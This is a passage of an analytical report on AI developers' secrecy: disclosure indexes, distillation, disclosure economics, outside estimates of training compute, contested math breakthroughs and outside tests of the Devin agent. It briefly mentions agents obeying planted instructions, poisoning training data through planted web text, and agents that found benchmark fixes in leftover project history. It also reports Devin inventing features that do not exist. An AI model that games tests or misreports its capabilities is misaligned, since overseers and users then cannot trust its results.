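By 2025 such omissions had become routine. Wan and colleagues record that Anthropic gave the same reason for not disclosing 27 of the 100 items, which was that the information was proprietary and the company was protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose 33 items, and Google acknowledged 30. Google gave more specific reasons for some of its omissions, which makes its case easier to examine.

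### Competition

Google told the index team that figures for training compute and model size could give rivals an idea of its approach, especially alongside a description of the architecture and the data. This is plausible, because training a leading model is expensive and a rival that knows which methods worked can skip the failed experiments. A competitor could also estimate the cost of matching the result from the training compute figure alone.

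The argument that disclosure helps rivals is much weaker for facts about safety. A rival learns almost nothing useful from the share of planted instructions that an agent follows, or from the name of the firm that tested it. A developer with a poor result does have a competitive reason to withhold it, because customers might leave if they saw it, but that is also why a buyer would want to see it.

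Competition for customers can also increase disclosure. Of the 13 companies in the index, 12 published tests of their models' abilities, which help to sell the product. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Staufer and colleagues found published scores on ability tests for nine of the 30 agents, but their developers often gave no safety results.

### Copying by rivals

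A rival can also copy a model without knowing how its developer built it. In distillation, a company sends a strong model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using distillation to build competing models.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported. Sources disagree about how much the copying has helped. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar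 with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

A rival can copy a model by training on its answers, a method called distillation. Hiding the training data or architecture doesn't prevent this, but hiding the model's written reasoning, the intermediate text that many models produce before they answer, makes it harder because the rival can't train on the steps. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model in 2024, it said it would show users only a summary of this text, and gave competitive advantage as one reason.

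This protection also prevents users from seeing the full reasoning, which might show why an agent preferred one airline to another, although a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what determined its answer. Ten of the 30 agents in the index gave users detailed records of their actions with visible reasoning, while six showed only a summary of the reasoning and no detailed record of tool use. The threat of distillation can justify withholding the reasoning, but it does not justify withholding the record of which sites the agent visited and what it sent to them, which would be much less useful to someone copying the model.

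### Misuse

Some details would help attackers. If a developer published the exact rule its agent uses to decide when a payment needs approval, a thief could design a payment that doesn't trigger it. Google told the index team that naming its training data sources could help people poison them by planting harmful text where Google expects to collect more data. Research on backdoors gives this some support, since an attacker has to get examples into the data to influence training.

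Developers can often describe a safeguard without making it easy to defeat. Wan and colleagues asked companies how they stop thieves from copying their models' weights, and eight of the 13, including Anthropic and Google, gave an adequate answer. Both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. An agent developer could likewise say that unusual payments need approval, and report how often this check fails in tests, without publishing the threshold that triggers it.

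A developer can restrict who uses a dangerous model without withholding facts about it, such as its safety results. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported one such restriction, OpenAI's decision in November 2026 to limit its cybersecurity model to vetted users.

Forecasts of misuse can also be too pessimistic. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The caution may still have been reasonable, since OpenAI could not have known this beforehand, and today's models can do far more harm. OpenAI also announced what it was withholding and why, and revisited the decision within a year, which developers seldom do for the technical details they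 withhold now.

### Lawsuits

Companies disclose least about their training data, which is also the disclosure most likely to get them sued. Authors and publishers have brought copyright cases against several developers, and a list of sources would help them find out whether their work was used. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, brought by authors. Wan and colleagues point out that disclosing risks can also hurt a company in court, since an injured customer could cite the document to show that the company knew of the danger.

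Legal risk probably explains much of developers' silence but justifies little of it, because a document that exposes a company to a claim may also be the evidence an injured person needs. A lawyer might reply that even blameless companies can face expensive lawsuits, and that a candid developer should not pay more than a secretive one. That is an argument for protecting honest reports from misuse in court, or for requiring every company to disclose the same things, as recent laws in California and the European Union partly do.

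### Keeping tests unspoiled

Developers, like users who write their own tests, have good reason to withhold the questions and answers, which could otherwise end up in future training data. A developer can still publish how many tasks it used, how it chose them, which tools the agent had and how often it failed. It can also give the questions to an outside tester under a confidentiality agreement, or publish them after it stops using them. Only two of the 13 companies, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts needed to repeat their tests of ability, and only IBM did so for tests of risk.

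Developers could also check how many of their test questions already appear in the training data, which would show how far the tests have been spoiled. None of the 13 companies published an adequate figure, so readers cannot tell which scores to discount. Yet a developer that keeps its questions secret to avoid spoiling its tests plainly regards the problem as serious.

### A developer that publishes its methods

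IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing how it built its Granite 3.3 model. It was the only one of the 13 companies to describe its training data in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and to give outsiders access to the data. It also published a cost estimate of about $10 million, made up of $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for finding good training settings, the main training run, and later training and experiments.

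IBM discloses information despite facing the same copyright law and hostile users as other developers, so neither makes disclosure impossible. Wan and colleagues conclude that differences in disclosure between companies come mostly from the companies' own choices, not from industry-wide pressures.

That conclusion may go too far, because IBM loses less by disclosing than OpenAI would. The $10 million model has only 8 billion parameters, and IBM was not trying to make it the most capable model, so knowing how it was made is worth less to a rival. IBM also sells mainly to businesses and advertises its openness to them. The models thought to have used the most training compute came from the companies that disclosed least about it. This could be because secrecy is worth more to the leading companies, or because large companies are simply in the habit of it.

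DeepSeek competed with the leading American companies and still disclosed much more than they did about how it built its R1 model. It got 44% of the points for compute and 75% for basic information about the model, while Anthropic got 0% and 25%, and OpenAI got 0% on both. But DeepSeek disclosed very little about risks or about what happened after release, which suggests that protecting trade secrets is not the only reason developers say little about safety.

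Some developers have no trade secrets to protect. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

### What silence tells a buyer

Economists have studied how buyers should interpret a seller's silence. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof considered a market in which only the sellers know the quality of their goods, and they cannot prove it to buyers. His main example was used cars, and "lemon" is American slang for a bad one.

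Suppose three sellers have products worth 90, 50 and 10 to a buyer, and none will accept less than 80% of what its product is worth. Buyers cannot tell the products apart, so they offer the average, 50. The seller of the best product wants at least 72 and leaves. Buyers then offer 30, the average of the other two, and the seller who wants at least 40 leaves as well. Only the product worth 10 is still for sale, although buyers would have paid a fair price for the better ones if they could have recognised them.

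Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that if sellers can prove their quality, all but the worst will do so, even when no law requires it. This holds if proof is free, nobody can fake it, and buyers know every seller has it. For example, suppose three sellers have products worth 90, 50 and 10. Buyers pay a seller who reveals its quality what the product is worth, and pay a silent seller the average value of the silent group's products. If all three stay silent, each gets 50. The best seller reveals its quality to get 90 instead, which lowers the silent average to 30. The middle seller then reveals to get 50, so buyers know that the seller who is still silent has the product worth 10.

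Now suppose it costs a seller 25 to reveal its quality. The cost might be the value of a trade secret, the risk of a lawsuit or the price of an outside test. Boyan Jovanovic (1982) and Robert Verrecchia (1983) developed the theory of such cases.

| Quality | Seller receives if it reveals, after the cost of 25 | Silent price when the seller decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 65 | 50, the average of all three | Reveals |
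| 50 | 25 | 30, the average of 50 and 10 | Stays silent |
| 10 | −15 | 30, the average of 50 and 10 | Stays silent |

The middle and worst sellers now both stay silent. Buyers pay the middle seller 30 for a product worth 50, but revealing that value would leave it with only 25. A buyer who assumed that every silent seller was the worst would be wrong half the time.

If buyers began by assuming that any silent seller was worth 10, the middle seller would do better to reveal and keep 25. Buyers who are more suspicious of silence can therefore get more disclosure, but if revealing cost more than 40, the middle seller would stay silent however suspicious buyers were.

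Developers have much more reason to withhold some facts about an agent than others. A developer loses almost nothing by saying that an outside firm tested its agent, and saying so would help sales. Suppose half of all agents have had such a test, and nine in ten developers of tested agents would mention it. Of every 100 agents, the developers of 5 tested and 50 untested ones would say nothing, so an agent whose developer says nothing has only a 9% chance of having been tested. A buyer therefore has good reason to be suspicious of the 23 agents for which Staufer and colleagues found nothing about outside testing. If only three in ten developers of tested agents would mention the test, the chance would be 41%, not far below the 50% the buyer started with. Training compute is more like this second case. Leading developers have strong commercial reasons to hide the figure whether it is large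 or small, so a buyer can infer little about it from their silence.

The Grossman and Milgrom argument also depends on sellers knowing the facts. A company that rents its model from OpenAI cannot say what data OpenAI used, so buyers can infer little about its product from its silence on training data. A small builder may also never have measured how often its agent obeys planted instructions. Silence on that point is worrying whether or not the developer has run the test, because a developer that hasn't does not know how often its agent obeys them.

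Buyers must also notice what is missing, and often they do not. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number and could either show it truthfully or say nothing, and a second player tried to guess it. The first player gained from high guesses and the second from accurate ones. First players tended to hide low numbers, and they gained by doing so because second players did not lower their guesses enough when they saw nothing.

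Business customers may be harder to fool, because their lawyers and purchasing departments ask questions. Wan and colleagues found that the four developers that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models. The researchers suggest that businesses have more use for this information, since a company that builds on a model takes on some of its risks. Four companies are too few to establish a link between business customers and disclosure, and IBM's near-perfect score raises their average considerably.

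The most demanding assumption is that nobody can fake the proof. If a developer with a poor agent can publish the same good figures as one with an excellent agent without being caught, buyers can't use the figures to tell the two apart, as in Akerlof's market. Most of the documents counted in the two indexes are companies' accounts of themselves.

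## How does secrecy about a breakthrough distort outside judgement?

When a company announces a breakthrough, it often publishes the result and keeps the method secret. Suppose a developer shows that its agent arranged a business trip through six cities, with every flight, hotel and meeting in the right order. Anyone can confirm the bookings with the airlines and hotels, but doing so leaves several questions open for a company thinking of buying the agent or a government thinking of regulating it.

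| What outsiders cannot tell | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How general the method is | An agent tuned for travel may be no better than others at paying invoices |
| How much came from computing power | If the trip took $5,000 of computing, few customers would pay for another |
| How much people helped | Staff may have chosen the route or corrected the agent halfway |
| How many attempts failed | One success in two attempts and one in 200 produce the same itinerary |
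| Who deserves the credit | The idea may have come from a rival or a university |
| What will follow | Rivals may copy a new idea sooner than they can build a bigger computer |

Developers choose which results to announce, so people who see only the announcements will tend to overestimate how often an agent succeeds. A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 suggests that guesses about computing power can also err mostly in one direction.

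### How outsiders estimate training compute

Forecasters use training compute to predict how capable future models will be, and some governments use it to decide which models to regulate. Most leading developers do not publish how much compute they use, so outsiders estimate it.

The amount of computation used in training is easy to estimate if the developer has published the size of the model and the amount of training text. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates the number of operations for an ordinary language model as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the computer needs about two operations per parameter to run the model and four more to work out how to adjust it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which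 gives 3.15 × 10²³ operations, close to OpenAI's own figure of 3.14 × 10²³.

If the developer keeps those two numbers secret, outsiders can start from the hardware:

training compute = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it achieves in practice. It is usually 30% to 50% in large training runs, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Suppose outsiders believe a company used 20,000 to 50,000 chips for two to four months, and that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second.

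| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 20,000 | 35,000 | 50,000 |
| Operations per second, per chip | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Days | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Training compute | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |

Each range spans a factor of 2.5 or less, but the errors multiply, so the high estimate is more than eight times the low one. Several rules on advanced AI apply above 10²⁶ operations. The middle estimate is almost exactly at that threshold, so an outsider could not tell whether the rules cover the model.

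Even when the hardware is unknown, outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI took models whose training compute was public, drew a curve relating compute to scores on each test, and used the curves to estimate compute for models whose developers kept it secret. To check the method, Epoch hid the known figure for one model at a time and estimated it from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate was 4.6 times the true figure for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 and about a third too low for Meta's largest Llama 3 model.

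This method's bias grows as developers improve, because the curves come from models that already exist. If a developer finds a more efficient way to train, its model will score higher than older ones that used the same compute, and anyone reading the curve will attribute the gain to extra compute. Epoch did not use the method for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro because the model came out later than those on the curve, so the estimate would probably have been too high.

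For some models, Epoch had little evidence beyond comparisons with related models. It reasoned that Anthropic had probably trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ operations and that Claude Opus 4 was larger, so Opus 4 had probably taken between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶. Epoch recorded 1.5 × 10²⁶ and labelled the figure "Speculative". Under its guide, speculative estimates can be wrong by a factor of 31 in either direction, but people who copy a number from a table often omit the label.

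### Anthropic's correction

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, clarified on X that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

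The statement showed outsiders that they had been wrong but did not include the right answer. It covers only "most" of the year's models, so the largest ones may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates, pointed this out in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) and suggested that the Mythos and Fable models were probably among the exceptions.

Nesov first guessed that the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, then lowered the guess after reading the disclosure. Nesov had assumed that each token passed through 650 billion parameters and that Anthropic had used 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ by the rule of six. Nesov now assumes 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵. Nesov also changed the assumed number format, which affects how fast the chips run. Many other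 combinations would fit under 10²⁶ equally well, so although outsiders now know more about the total, they know hardly more about the method.

Epoch does not appear to have replied by 5 December. Its estimate for Opus 4 may still be right, since Anthropic released that model in 2025 and Kaplan was describing models from 2026. Outsiders also have to take the correction on trust. A company whose models stay under 10²⁶ may escape some legal duties, so Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but that is not evidence that the correction is wrong.

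The figure also leaves out the computing power used to find the method. Josh You's analysis for Epoch, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10²⁶ operations on chips like those in the table would take about 70 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $140 million, less than 2% of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest pays for running the models for customers, and some pays for experiments, but the total does not show how much goes to each. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A rival that read only the headline figure could badly underestimate the cost of reaching the same result without Anthropic's methods.

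Kaplan also published a curve of Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published OpenAI's curve in November and proposed that companies use the measure to set common limits on development. Neither company had shared this much before, but the curves are hard to interpret without the methods behind them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, because later training improved them. The two companies also measure loss on different texts, so readers cannot compare the curves directly.

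METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that the loss on OpenAI's curve had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Measured improvement in what the models could do had not sped up to match, and researchers disagree about why.

### What the errors do to forecasts

Forecasters usually divide progress in AI into two parts, more compute and better methods. They cannot observe the improvement in methods directly, so they estimate the growth in compute and attribute the rest of the progress to methods. Suppose that matching this year's best model with last year's methods would take 24 times last year's compute. If the developer used four times as much compute, better methods account for the remaining factor of six. If it used only twice as much, they account for a factor of twelve. So a forecaster who overestimates the growth in compute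 will underestimate the improvement in methods.

The bias in estimates based on test scores grows as methods improve, so it does not cancel when the forecaster divides one year's compute by the previous year's, as an error that stayed the same every year would. Epoch AI finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls severalfold each year, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but calls the existing estimates "incredibly uncertain" because the data are limited.

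The error also affects predictions of who will be able to build what, and when. Suppose the compute needed for a certain ability falls threefold each year, and a small group can run 10²⁵ operations. The group would catch up in about 3.1 years if the first model with that ability took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but in about 2.1 years if it took 10²⁶. Governments that overestimated the first model's compute threefold would therefore have a year less to prepare than they thought.

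That is why backslashN called Anthropic's news "really bad" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computers. One proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would watch every computer large enough to use them dangerously. If dangerous models need less compute than the planners assumed, smaller computers that nobody watches might be enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and methods have since become three times as efficient, a copy would still take 10²⁶. Both arguments are reasonable, and Anthropic has not published the number that would decide between them.

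Sometimes the dispute is over what caused a company's progress. METR estimated in November 2026 that research at Anthropic had sped up over the past year, and that AI caused 80% of the increase. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that the share was below half, because Anthropic would also have bought more computers for experiments. The argument uses a simple model in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the work researchers get done, progress speeds up by 46% with the same computers, but doubles in speed if the company also doubles its computers. The two explanations favour different policies, since a limit on research computers would have much more effect in the second case.

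Secrecy also makes it hard to tell how general an advance is. Some training methods help only at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A university that tried the technique on a small model would conclude that it was nearly worthless. Davidson asks AI companies to publish measurements at several scales, because at present only they can make them.

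### What the errors do to rules

Outside estimates of a model's training compute matter more when legislators are choosing a threshold than after the law is in force, when a regulator can order the company to reveal the figure. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that threshold by the end of 2028. Such forecasts start from estimates of existing models' training compute, and if those are too high, fewer models will cross the threshold than legislators expect.

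Epoch AI has warned that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that raising them is risky, because if leading models already fall below 10²⁶, a higher threshold would exempt some of the models legislators most wanted to cover.

Even an honest compute figure can mislead if the reporting rule leaves out some of the compute used to develop a model. According to Epoch AI, the first stage of training accounted for 90% to 99% of the total compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers now also use a lot of compute on distillation and on generating artificial training data, which rules often don't count. Two companies could therefore report the same figure for models that took very different amounts of compute.

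### Mathematics contests and their conditions

A secret method seems easier to judge in mathematics, because an answer is right or wrong whoever produced it. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI system had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Each system scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. Official Olympiad graders marked Google's answers, and OpenAI had three former medallists mark its answers.

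On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote online about what such scores mean. He imagined a human team whose leader changes the rules. The leader might give the students several days for each problem, rewrite the questions in an easier form, let the students use reference books or work together, and suggest promising approaches. The leader might then submit only the best of the students' answers. If none was good enough, the leader might quietly withdraw the team, and nobody would learn that it had taken part. The students would still have written every solution, but a team that would not have earned bronze under normal conditions might now win gold.

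A simple calculation illustrates Tao's point about choosing the best answer. A system that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 separate attempts. If it can also recognise the right answer, it will look almost perfect. That ability is real, but it takes 32 times as much computation as a single attempt and depends on having some way to recognise a right answer. It also depends on being able to try repeatedly, which an agent sending a payment cannot do.

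The two companies revealed some of the conditions their systems worked under. OpenAI said its model had worked within the contest's time limits, without tools or internet access. Google said its system explored several lines of reasoning at once, and that it had given the system a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints. Neither announcement gave the amount of computing used. Tao declined to comment on companies' own reports of contest results unless they had disclosed the method before the contest. That rule is strict, but it stops teams from withdrawing silently, because they have already announced their entry.

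### 722 manuscripts and a disputed proof

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts, far more than anyone could quickly read. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), an unreleased model had written the papers, which contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error.

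This time outsiders could work out a rough success rate. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The model made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. Without the total, a reader could have assumed that the model solves most of the problems it is given. The 9% is still hard to interpret because it depends on how difficult the problems were and combines complete and partial solutions. It also doesn't show what each attempt cost.

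It can be harder to establish who deserves credit for a breakthrough than whether it succeeded. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The proof shows that the equations describing how fluids flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, which adds up to roughly a century of work by a single agent.

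The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the two months before the announcement, and OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, written with a lot of help from AI. Their proof needs no outside force.

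The later proof shows that Buckmaster and Alpöge had a strong approach, but it cannot show where OpenAI's approach came from. Mathematicians often reach the same idea independently, especially when a problem is famous and the tools are new. But even a rumour that an approach works can save a rival months, without the rival ever seeing the work. To settle the matter, an independent reviewer would need dated drafts from both sides, the instructions OpenAI's staff gave the agents, and the company's records of who had access to Buckmaster's prompts. OpenAI holds most of this evidence. Any customer who worried that a developer had learned from their confidential work would be in the same position as Buckmaster.

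### Proofs that need no trust in their maker

Readers can accept the theorem without settling that argument, because a computer has checked the proof. A proof written in a language such as Lean states every definition and step unambiguously. A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. An ordinary computer can do this check, given some time, even if finding the proof took 10,000 agents.

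The author's honesty makes no difference to the kernel's result. Readers still have to trust the kernel, but it is short enough for experts to study, and anyone worried about the kind of hidden flaw Ken Thompson described can run a second checker written by other people. Readers must also check that the theorem in the file is the one they care about. If the author had defined a smooth force wrongly, the computer would have verified a valid proof of a different theorem. So a mathematician needs to read the definitions and the final statement carefully, but can rely on the computer to check the hundreds of pages between them.

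The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code of this kind. For the other 400 or so, readers had to check the argument themselves or rely on OpenAI.

A checked proof still leaves every question in the table at the start of this section unanswered. The kernel's check does not distinguish a proof that a model wrote alone in an hour from one that fifty mathematicians steered for a year, and the file contains no record of failed attempts. The checked proof is good evidence that the theorem is true, but weak evidence about what the model will do with the next problem.

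Most claims about agents have even less support. Unlike a theorem, which is one fixed statement, a claim that an agent books travel reliably covers thousands of future tasks on changing websites. To check that an agent chose the best flight, someone would need every fare on offer at that moment and an agreed meaning of "best". A claim that an agent never reads unrelated email is even harder to check, because it is about what the agent did not do.

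Programmers can prove some narrow claims about the software around the model. They could prove that a scaffold never sends a payment above $400, because that is a precise rule about ordinary code. But nobody has found a way to state "acts in the user's interest" precisely enough for a computer to check. For example, Devin's developer announced the coding agent in 2024 without publishing the method, so outsiders had to rely on tests.

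### Judging by results

Some people would reply that none of this should bother a customer. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and most drivers could not describe an engine. If an agent books the right flights at a fair price, the customer has little reason to care whether its developer used 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations to train it, or who first thought of the method.

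For many purchases this is right. Using an agent can even answer some questions that an announcement leaves open. A customer who gives a travel-booking agent some invoices to pay will soon find out how general it is. If staff secretly helped with the demonstration, the agent will do worse without them. The reply holds best when customers can see the result, when mistakes show up quickly and do little harm, and when next month's tasks resemble this month's.

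Ordinary use can miss a harm that is rare or hidden, and so can a buyer's own tests. People took aspirin for decades before doctors learned, in the 1980s, that it was linked to a dangerous illness in children. Price can also mislead customers. If a developer sells an agent for less than it costs to run, customers will not notice how much computing it needs until the price goes up.

Forecasters and legislators, however, need to know about models that do not exist yet. They can learn how good today's agent is by using it, but not whether the next improvement will take a new idea or a computer ten times the size.

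OpenAI wrote the 722 manuscripts with a model it had not released, so on the day they appeared no outside mathematician could test the model on new problems to see how often it failed.

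## How have claims about agents fared when outsiders tested them?

Cognition, a start-up with ten employees, announced the programming agent Devin on 12 March 2024 and called it "the first AI software engineer". Cognition let only selected people use Devin until December, so most programmers had to judge the claim from the company's own evidence and other people's accounts.

### What Cognition explained at the launch

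In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Cognition's chief executive, Wu (2024), wrote that "our advances in long-term reasoning and planning" let Devin carry out tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". Wu described the agent's tools (a command line, a code editor and a browser) but not the advances.

Reporters who asked about Cognition's methods learned little. VentureBeat's *Cognition emerges from stealth to launch AI engineer Devin* noted that the company had not said how it built Devin, or whether the model was its own or someone else's. Wu told Ashlee Vance of Bloomberg, who had tried Devin, little more than that the team had found ways to combine large language models such as GPT-4 with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Vance was still impressed. According to Freethink's *Startup unveils “world’s first” complete AI software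 engineer*, Devin built Vance a website in five to ten minutes.

*On Devin*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called Cognition's decision to keep quiet "not only the safe but also the smart thing". A commenter there predicted that Devin would be GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with a messy set of instructions around them. Nobody outside the company could check either view. By the end of the month, Cognition was seeking a $2 billion valuation (Mollman, 2024, *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation*).

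### The benchmark score

The most precise claim in the launch post was a score of 13.86% on SWE-bench. This benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, contains 2,294 problems that people had reported in open-source software projects. The agent gets the project's code and the text of the report, and has to change the code to fix the problem. The change counts as a solution if it passes the tests that came with the project's own fix.

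Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024), published three days after the launch, reported that Devin had attempted 570 randomly chosen problems from the benchmark and solved 79. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 11% to 17%, so luck in the choice of problems cannot explain its lead over earlier systems.

| System | What it had | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | A search tool that picked the files to edit | 1.96% |
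| Claude 2 | The names of the right files | 4.80% |
| Devin | The whole project, and 45 minutes to work | 13.86% |
| Devin, on 100 problems | The same, plus the tests it had to pass | 23% |

Cognition ran the test carefully. It deleted later versions of each project so that Devin could not look up the fix, restored any test files Devin had altered, and read the successful runs for signs of copying. It also published Devin's code changes, which anyone could rerun. Deleting the later versions turned out to be important. In September 2025 researchers reported that agents taking a newer version of the benchmark had found fixes in project history that the organisers had not removed.

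The comparison with Claude 2 was less informative. Claude 2 had to write its answer without running anything, while Devin could run the code, read the error messages and try again. Devin took more than ten minutes on 72% of the tasks it solved. Its lead could therefore have come entirely from a scaffold that allowed retries, not from better reasoning. Within weeks, a Princeton team released SWE-agent, an open-source scaffold that used GPT-4 and solved 12.5% of the full benchmark, which is within Devin's 95% interval. This result does not show how Cognition built Devin, but it does show that others could get about the same score without knowing how.

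Most press coverage did not mention how low Devin's score was. In the month Devin launched, Gergely Orosz pointed out in *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* that it had solved about one problem in seven, and that a senior engineer should solve nearly all of them.

### The freelance job

Cognition also released a video of Devin doing a paid job from Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers. In April 2024, on the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, the programmer Carl Brown went through the video and compared it with the job advertisement.

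The customer wanted to run existing models that detect road damage, and asked for detailed instructions for doing so on a server rented from Amazon. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the advertisement, leaving out the request for instructions in the second, and told it to figure out the rest. Devin wrote code, ran the models and produced a report on the results instead of the instructions the customer had asked for.

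Brown also noticed that the video showed Devin repairing an error in a file that was not in the customer's project and that Devin had created itself. According to ITPro's *The world's 'first AI software engineer' isn't living up to expectations*, Brown did the job in 36 minutes, while Devin took six hours. The six hours come from times visible in the video and may include periods when Devin was idle.

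*The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* quotes Brown as calling Devin's work "kind of impressive" but Cognition's statement that viewers would see Devin get paid for work "just a lie". Brown could establish the mismatch without access to Devin because the advertisement was public. Outsiders could not have made the comparison if Cognition had invented its own example.

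### Twenty tasks at Answer.AI

In January 2025, three members of the research lab Answer.AI reported a longer trial in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025). Of the 20 tasks they recorded from their own work, 14 failed, 3 succeeded and 3 were inconclusive.

| Kind of task | Succeeded | Failed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new project | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Do research | 1 | 2 | 0 |
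| Analyse existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modify an existing project | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Devin did well on the first task, copying data from one online service into a spreadsheet. Devin took about an hour, but a person had to spend only a few minutes on it. Other tasks took far more of the team's time than they saved. One member spent several hours on Devin's attempts to add a feature, then gave up and wrote it without Devin in about 90 minutes. Devin also spent more than a day trying to set up several applications in a way that the hosting service does not support, and made up features that the service does not have.

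The team could not find a pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed. All three successes in the table were on tasks that did not involve existing code, but there was about a one in seven chance of this happening if the successes had fallen at random among the 20 tasks.

Twenty tasks are also too few to measure the success rate well. A true rate p is compatible with 3 successes in 20, at the usual 95% level, if

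|0.15 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20)

The results are consistent with Devin completing anywhere from roughly 5% of tasks, which would make it nearly useless, to 36%. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points either way, the team would have needed about 200 tasks, which would have taken ten months at the same pace.

The tasks were not a random sample of programming work. At least six involved nbdev or FastHTML, specialised tools that Answer.AI relies on, and Husain thought Devin had particular trouble with the lab's own tools. The people who set the tasks also graded them. They counted one piece of research as a success even though its code was not fully correct, and called the impossible hosting task inconclusive.

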